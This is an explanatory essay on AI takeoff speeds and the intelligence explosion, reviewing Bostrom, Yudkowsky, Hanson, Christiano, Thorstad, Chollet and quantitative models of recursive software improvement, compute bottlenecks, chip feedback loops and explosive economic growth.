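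Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might be low around human level. An AI might reach human level and then quickly read the whole internet, or a project that had used little hardware might suddenly buy much more. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would have made such easy gains before reaching human level. Current practice supports this objection, since companies train language models on a large share of the public web from the start and spend enormous sums on chips.

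Bostrom also suggested that a single missing insight might be delaying human-level AI, and that discovering it would take AI from below human ability to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this because intelligence is complicated and AI research had progressed slowly but steadily for 60 years. Progress is no longer slow, but each new model is still somewhat better than the last, so a single decisive insight looks unlikely.

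The remaining possibility is that optimization power rises enormously. The same reading group participant accepted that effort would increase once people became excited about a project, but pointed out that this happens with many kinds of projects without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. To answer this objection, Bostrom would have needed to estimate how much effort an AI could add and when the crossover would come.

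### What people could do in each takeoff

Bostrom's chapter is also the classic statement of why speed matters for preparation. He describes what people could do in each of his three takeoffs:

- **Slow, over decades or centuries.** People could respond as events unfolded. They could train experts, try out safety methods, replace the ones that failed, and negotiate treaties along with ways to enforce them.
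- **Moderate, over months or years.** People would have some chance to respond, but little time to study the situation or agree on a plan. They would have to rely mostly on institutions and security systems that already existed.
- **Fast, over minutes to days.** Almost nobody would have time to deliberate, and people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. The outcome would depend on what they had prepared beforehand.

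If a safety inspectorate took three years to set up, the work could begin during a slow takeoff, but the inspectorate would have to exist before a fast one. A moderate takeoff would last "months or years", so an inspectorate started during it might or might not be ready in time.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the lines differently from Bostrom. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades, so a three-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. An expert's prediction of a "fast takeoff" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes a length of time. The more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, avoids the labels and compares the pace of change with the pace at which institutions act. It warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

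Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A government that noticed the first doubling immediately would have less than a year left. The model shows what would happen if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, behaved in a particular way, but it gives no reason to expect that behaviour.

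### One system pulling ahead, or many improving together

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. They argued in a series of blog posts that began in November 2008 and again in person in 2011, and their book collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky thought one team might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works, after which its AI could improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Hanson thought progress would come from many small pieces of knowledge, spread across firms that copy and trade with one another.

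In his opening post, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that plans to keep improving its own tools until it can take over one industry after another, and he asks whether anyone should invest in it. Real companies rarely work like this, because they buy most of their tools from others and their competitors can buy the same ones. Yudkowsky could reply that no earlier tool has been able to do the thinking of its own inventors. Both argue from analogy, and they disagree about whether AI is similar enough to other tools for the comparison to hold.

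Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say that AI helps with their research, which seems closer to Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about what happens once AI no longer needs the researchers, so this doesn't refute it.

Whether one project or many would lead is a separate question from how fast AI would improve, since many companies could improve their AI together within a year. But it affects which preparations would help. If one project could pull far ahead, watching a handful of laboratories closely would matter most, and the wider economy might give little warning. If many advanced together, outsiders would see more of what was coming, but limiting the pace would require all of them to agree.

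In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the subject with a technical report on the returns from "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to produce more intelligence. He calls the economics of an intelligence explosion "an open problem" in a section title, so even the idea's best-known advocate did not think the arguments had settled the question.

### Why Christiano's "slow" is still fast

In 2018, Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be slow, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten.

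Christiano mainly argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would already have a huge effect. This weaker AI could also help improve AI, though more slowly than the very powerful one would. The world would therefore be changing rapidly before the most powerful systems arrived. He thinks this reasoning has a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

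Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Human brains are not vastly different from chimpanzee brains, but humans built a civilisation and chimpanzees didn't. If AI slightly below human level were about as useful as a chimpanzee, its economic effect would be small until it suddenly became enormous. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful. This is a good reply for general usefulness, but a weaker one for research. An AI that does all but one of the steps in research may add little speed until somebody automates the last one, because it still has to wait for a person to do it.

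Christiano's slow takeoff would leave far less time than the name suggests. If a four-year doubling was followed immediately by a one-year doubling, output would quadruple in five years, which takes about 70 years at 2 per cent growth. There could also be little warning, because growth of 5, 10, 20 and 45 per cent in successive years doubles output in four years, and the first of those years could look like an ordinary boom. By the time the second year's figures were published, about two years might remain before output began to double annually.

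Economic output may also be a poor guide to the timing of an intelligence explosion. If AI capabilities advanced well before they affected the economy, the decisive period would come before the economic boom. Alternatively, useful but limited AI could raise output for years before any intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad on growth and diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that defenders of the singularity, such as Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, assume far more growth than their arguments support. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, as computer hardware long did, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. An intelligence explosion would require faster growth, sustained over many doublings. He argues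 that such growth is so implausible at the outset that its defenders need strong evidence for it, and that showing it to be physically possible isn't enough.

Thorstad uses world population as an example of growth that didn't last. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times faster than exponentially, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

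He expects AI research to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took about 18 times as much research to keep up that pace.

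These cases show that research gets harder, but an intelligence explosion could still happen if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The chip example could even support the opposite conclusion. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their effort might have grown in line with chip capacity, which is far more than it needed to grow to sustain that pace. The comparison is rough, because making chips also requires factories and experiments require more than thinking. Still, Thorstad's examples can't settle the matter without an estimate of how quickly AI research itself gets harder.

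Chalmers answered the objection about diminishing returns differently, arguing that AI could become much faster even if it didn't become much cleverer. In his later *Reply*, he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, did in five years. It would be formidable even if they could have had any of its thoughts themselves. But the Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking alone would not have done in a second.

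Thorstad's argument is strongest against the most extreme form of the explosion, in which growth continues until AI is hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. But a much smaller speed-up could leave too little time to prepare. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed for a single year and then slowed down, growth would level off as he predicts, but a decade of progress would still have arrived before most laws could take effect.

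### What it means for intelligence to double

All these growth rates presuppose a scale for measuring intelligence, and it isn't clear that there is one. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. If successive AI systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a test, each score is ten times the last. On a logarithmic version of the test, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains are 100, 50 and 33 per cent, and returns appear to be diminishing.

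Thorstad considers the claim that machine intelligence, like hardware, has doubled every two years for 50 years, which would make it 33 million times greater. He asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for this claim to be both true and as important as advocates of the singularity need it to be. If a 33-million-fold increase got machines only as far as they had come by 2024, a further thousandfold increase might not be very dramatic.

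Chalmers suggests basing the argument on a specific ability that can amplify itself, such as programming, instead of on general intelligence. If better programmers can build AI that is better still at programming, that ability could explode, and other abilities would improve to the extent that they depend on it. This version suits modern AI, whose progress in writing code is easy to observe. It leaves open which other abilities would improve with programming. Chalmers thinks science is a more plausible candidate than happiness, and expects calculation to correlate with intelligence more closely than wisdom does. An explosion in programming could leave very little time to secure computer networks but have much less effect on the time available to negotiate a treaty on biological weapons, for example.

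### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its upbringing and the civilisation around it. Most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions that earlier generations created, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only somewhat more. He added that self-improving loops are already common. Science, for example, produces instruments and methods that help with more science, but in his view its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

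Some commentators on Chalmers's paper had made similar points about bodies and culture. In his *Reply*, Chalmers said that if these are crucial to intelligence, developers can build them in, by giving AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Modern AI also starts with much of what people have written. So dependence on surroundings doesn't stop AI from overtaking humans.

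An AI might rewrite its own code in an afternoon, but laboratories, supply chains and scientific instruments would not improve as quickly, and they would slow AI down if progress came to depend on them. Chollet's remark about science is also less decisive than it seems. Human scientists became more numerous but hardly any cleverer, so the history of science doesn't include the increase in intelligence that Good thought would speed up progress.

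### From a possible loop to its speed

Argument alone gives good reason to think that AI could improve itself. Designing AI takes intelligence, and nobody has found a reason why humans should be the best possible designers. But argument alone doesn't establish how fast self-improvement would be. To conclude that it would be fast, Chalmers had to add a separate premise, that AI smarter than humans would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

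In his illustration, each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the hundredfold gain in intelligence arrives in just under four. But by then the AI would have to think more than 500 trillion times as fast as at the start.

More realistically, each generation would take at least three months, because each new model needs a training run like the largest ones today. The first four generations would still take three years and nine months, but the other 45 would take three months each, so the hundredfold gain would take 15 years instead of four. Each generation would still be 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. If that 10 per cent gain halved with every generation, AI would never reach the hundredfold gain on either schedule.

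## Mathematical models of AI improving its own software

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for research that gets harder as a technology improves. If AI does the research, the same equation describes AI improving its own software. It includes a number for how much each gain helps with the next, which researchers can try to estimate. Good and Chalmers had to assume that each gain would help enough.

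### The basic model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given amount of computing. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it, and let g be the rate at which S grows. Then:

g = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

The constant *a* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the benefit of more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is lower. At 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 50% faster. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve software half as fast once it is four times as good.

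Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if β is larger.

The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. Researchers can estimate it from the years when people did all the research. If software improved at a steady rate in those years, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. This happens when software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

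The table shows how long five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take with λ = 1.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Five doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Five doublings, if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 34 months | 8 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 60 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 31 years | almost 8 years |

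*r* determines whether progress speeds up, but how long it takes depends largely on the starting pace. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the loop accelerates and would reach a mathematical singularity after 41 months, yet its first five doublings take almost three years. A loop that doubles every 3 months without accelerating completes five doublings in 15 months. The second loop would be the greater threat to a government that needs two years to respond.

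λ matters too, because it controls how strongly *r* is felt. If λ is 0.3 and the first doubling takes 3 months, five doublings take about 12 months at *r* = 2 and 24 months at *r* = 0.5. With λ at 1, the same two values of *r* gave 8 months and almost 8 years.

### Estimates of *r*

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that the software feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and keep accelerating without any more chips. Its evidence was the rate at which past research had improved AI algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that rate for several kinds of software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reported that these estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, and put the chance that the software loop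 would accelerate at about 50 per cent.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, explain in more detail how they derived a value of *r* from historical data for a world in which AI does the research. They start from Epoch's figure for computer vision, the software that recognises images, because they consider those data the best available, and then adjust it five times.

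| Consideration | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Past growth in the efficiency of training vision systems, set against growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The compute available for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
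| Researchers would no longer get ever larger hardware, with easy discoveries at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 per cent chance that *r* starts above 1. Only the 1.4 comes directly from data on research and its results. The adjustment for capability has the largest effect. Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2 after weighing small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, against studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without that adjustment, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and the loop would slow down from the beginning. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much a smarter AI researcher contributes compared with several ordinary ones, which nobody has measured well.

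The historical figure may also be too high for AI because it comes from human researchers, and AI agents may duplicate one another's work more than people do. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, reviews experiments with groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He concludes that more agents solve many problems faster but often can't solve much harder ones. If that holds for AI research, λ is lower for agents than for people, and an *r* estimated from human teams is too high. Naam admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

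### From *r* to a number of months

To turn *r* into a duration, Davidson and Houlden had to choose a starting pace. They imagine that a company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect research to speed up by less than that. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario expected overall AI progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Other methods gave estimates of 5 to 28 times for software progress. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

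They assume that software has recently doubled about every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. At eight times that pace, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. They also assume that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as it approaches them. They say this range involves a fair amount of guesswork. It is based partly on comparing how much computation AI training needs with how much a human brain does in 30 years of learning.

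The simulation then draws values at random from all these ranges, thousands of possible combinations in effect, and counts how often progress reaches a given speed:

- It compresses at least 3 years of AI progress into one year in 57 per cent of cases, and into four months in 41 per cent.
- It compresses at least 10 years of progress into one year in 18 per cent of cases, and into four months in 12 per cent.

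A "year of progress" here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so 3 years of overall progress requires 6 years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

With every quantity set to its median, their equations produce those 24 doublings in about ten months. The pace rises by only about a sixth, peaking after eight doublings, and then declines as *r* drops below 1. In this central case, the short window comes almost entirely from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Acceleration matters more for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before. Even the fastest start is only 32 times as fast, so the rest would have to come from the feedback loop.

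A sudden jump is unrealistic, because weaker AI would already have been speeding up research and would have used up some of the easy discoveries. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years, and found much the same compression of progress. A gradual increase would be easier to prepare for, because research would visibly speed up before it was fully automated.

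Training time is harder to reconcile with this pace. If each doubling took 11 days, about eight would occur during one three-month training run. Davidson and Houlden reply that a company could use some of its software gains to shorten training, and their results barely changed when they required training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. But if every important gain required a three-month run, much of the progress in the simulation would have to wait for the next model.

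Two other assumptions affect the time available for preparation in opposite directions. The simulation holds compute constant, although companies would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster. It also leaves out any pause to understand the new systems, test their safety or assess legal risks, so rules requiring such pauses would lengthen its timelines. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers.

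### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips could soon have far more AI systems doing research than it has compute for their experiments. Whether this slows progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Better thinking could help the systems choose more promising experiments, design them more carefully or test ideas at a small scale. But some ideas, however well chosen, may need tests that use a lot of compute.

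Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, thinking and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, like drivers and lorries. At zero, extra thinking is useless without extra compute. The table shows how much effective research a company would get from more thinking on a fixed amount of compute, if the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

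| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. In the row for σ = 0.5, that would less than double the amount of effective research. But the ceiling in that row is 2 because the weights are equal. If compute had a weight of a tenth, the ceiling would be 10. A compute bottleneck therefore prevents endless acceleration but still allows a large one-off speed-up, which could leave very little time to pass a law or set up an inspection agency.

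Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the software loop can explode in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the basic model. If σ is 1, the benefit of more thinking shrinks according to its share of the research, so with a share of one half, λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, the loop can explode only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

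Davidson and Houlden assumed that σ is 1 and included the share of thinking in their estimate of *r*. If σ is lower, the feedback loop in their model would weaken as the number of AI researchers grew.

#### Why the two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

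When Whitfill and Wu measure research compute directly, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and research labor is 2.58. At that value the two inputs are strong substitutes, so a software explosion is at least possible.

Their alternative counts experiments instead. It assumes that researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, and that these experiments cost more as the models grow. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the best models need 100 times as much of it. Each experiment then costs ten times as much, and a company that buys 100 times as much research compute can run only as many experiments as before. In the first version, these purchases count as a big shift towards compute. In the second, the company kept paying for the same number of experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that its researchers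 couldn't do without them. This version gives σ as −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make thinking and experiments perfect complements.

Both figures are doubtful because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute at each company. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of research to training compute, so the second version assumes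 that this number never changed. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The figure of 2.58 is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where compute eventually stops the loop. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

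The disagreement is about how well small experiments can predict what will work in large models. The bottleneck remains if the accuracy of these predictions stays constant, but if AI kept improving it, a fixed stock of chips would support more and more useful experiments. To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

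People could become a bottleneck in the same way as compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Without the second effect, the human tasks would eventually hold back research, even if chips could run millions of AI researchers. The paper deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its model can't show whether people or compute would become the bottleneck first.

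### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep speeding up if people, chips and money stopped increasing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their test follows one trip round the loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency grows when research effort grows, which is *r*;
2. how much AI's capabilities improve when software becomes more efficient;
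3. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.

If the product is above 1, each trip around the loop produces more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. To sustain the loop, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, which means about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

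Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's help with engineering was still hard to detect. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger, since recent models have added more to research than early ones did.

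This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already pass the test. Other evidence makes the loop less likely to pass. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is only 2 to 4 per cent per point over 16 points. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be more than tripling each year, which would lower *r*.

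In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the lower METR figures, it would fall short by a factor of 3.5 to 7, compared with less than 2 on the Anthropic figure. Such disagreements could therefore come largely from how much weight people give to what researchers say about their own productivity.

Faster progress would not settle the question by itself, because companies keep adding other inputs. When METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, critics mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* replied that the company's spending on compute had grown even faster.

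According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas showed in autumn 2026 that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But Davidson and Houlden also assume that ideas get harder to find, and they still get an *r* above 1 in most cases. Rising costs show that β is positive, but acceleration depends on whether β is larger than λ, and each unit of progress can become more expensive in either case.

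### Why an acceleration might not last or spread

Even if the loop passed the test, it could fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of its own development than with others, which could cause "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

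For several months, a spurt like this could look like the start of an explosion. Governments would have to decide whether to act before they knew if the spurt would continue, and a series of false alarms might make them slower to respond to a real one.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and much of the work of improving AI algorithms is of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could therefore get rapidly better at AI research, mathematics and programming while progress elsewhere stays slow. But a narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn, and progress could then spread quickly to other fields.

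The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on the size of the computers that run them. Past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found gains of about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at a small scale. If this pattern is a basic feature of AI, better algorithms would stop helping until companies had more chips. But it could instead reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies expected to have larger computers every year and had little reason to search for methods that suited smaller ones. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

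### The slower loops through chips

If software improvements alone couldn't sustain the acceleration, AI might still do so by improving chips or making more of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, which differ in what AI would have to automate and how long each cycle would take. For each loop, the last column gives the chance that progress would accelerate if that loop and all the earlier ones ran together.

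| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance with earlier loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to update factories and produce the new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Mining, building chip factories and running them | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

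The three types of intelligence explosion differ in how many of these loops they need. A software explosion needs only the first, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs both, plus robots that build more chip factories. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The slowest loop has the best chance of accelerating, because machines that build machines can largely avoid diminishing returns. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, returns are already about 1, and any improvement in robot design raises them. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues rely on historical data, in which each doubling of investment in hardware research led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect fewer when AI supplies only the thinking, but probably still more than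 one.

These loops may be slow at first even if they are likely to accelerate. If the chip-production loop had *r* = 2 and λ = 1, as in the first row of the earlier table, but its first doubling took two years, five doublings would take more than five and a half years. A better chip design would also take time to have an effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, although companies could benefit sooner by using more of the new chips for their largest training runs.

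They estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits, with large uncertainty. Better chips could add a factor of a million, and more factories on Earth another 100,000. They think three courses of events are fairly plausible:

- In the gradual case, progress accelerates only once all three loops are running. It starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast later.
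- In the bumpy case, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. The chip loops take over afterwards, slowly at first.
- In the rapid case, software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so the other loops start quickly and there is no noticeable pause.

In the gradual case, people could start preparing after AI had taken over software research and still have years to finish. In the bumpy case, a government that was not ready for the software burst would have a second chance to prepare before the next acceleration, but would face much more capable AI by then. In the rapid case, almost all preparations would have to be finished before the software loop began.

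Who would have to cooperate also depends on which loop drives the explosion. A software explosion could happen inside one company, most likely in the United States, using chips it already owned. An explosion that also relied on better chips would require firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion would probably involve China and the Gulf states as well. More governments would then have to agree on any limits, but each would control something the others needed, and new chip factories are much harder to hide than new software.

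## Economic models and data on explosive growth

An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement in AI, while explosive growth is a rapid rise in world output, so either could happen without the other. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the usual threshold of 30 per cent a year, but measures growth from the previous peak in world output so that a quick recovery from a war or a slump doesn't count.

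An AI company might make ten years of progress in one year but use the new models only for its own research. World output would still grow by its usual 3 per cent or so, and governments would get no warning from the growth figures.

Suppose that AI stops improving once it can do ordinary jobs about as well as people, but that companies can cheaply build more of it, along with robots. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which automated factories run by such AI can double in number every two years if they do nothing else. If they spend three-quarters of their capacity on this, their number grows by 32 per cent a year. Starting from 1 per cent of the world's output, they would need more than 16 years to match the rest, so people would have warning of this kind of explosion.

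### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth has sped up before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three "modes" of steady exponential growth describe the estimates well, each over a hundred times faster than the one before.

| Mode | Output doubles every | When it becomes the larger part of the economy |
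|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| A possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | perhaps within a century |

Hanson got the last row by assuming that the next change of mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. The result is hard to take literally, because an economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times as large after a year.

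The forecast also depends heavily on which curve Hanson chose. Adding four modes together fits the estimates almost as well as the curve he prefers, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. With that sum, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years, and four years is too slow to count as explosive. His preferred curve dated the change to 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

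Growth since then has also been slower than the model predicted. If the world economy had been halfway between farming and industry in 2020, it should have been growing by almost 6 per cent a year and speeding up. Actual growth has been about half that. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode of growth.

The data are also a problem. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so Hanson used figures that an economic historian had derived from population estimates. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a participant who had published his own model of long-run growth called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to ordinary argument.

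Long periods of steady growth have ended before, but history is weaker evidence of how long a future change would take. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, because the two competed for land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, and the shift from farming to industry was much more gradual.

### Work that stays hard to automate

Amdahl's law applies to a whole economy as well as to a research project. If a year's output takes 100 hours of work and AI does 50 of those hours' work instantly and at no cost, the total time only halves. Output doubles once the people who did the automated work move to the remaining tasks. If that doubling takes ten years, output grows by about 7 per cent a year.

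Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would raise output almost 14-fold. For automation alone to produce that growth, the human work needed for a given amount of output would have to fall from 100 hours to about 7. After another ten years at that pace, it would be half an hour.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) turned this into a full model of the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They assume that every task is essential, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. In one simulation, firms automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100 per cent, yet the economy settles into steady growth and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people don't spend a growing share of their money on them. Most of the money goes to the few tasks that still need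 people, which Aghion and his colleagues call "weak links". They note that this result requires automation to be the only kind of technological change. If the machines themselves also kept improving, growth would generally not stay so steady.

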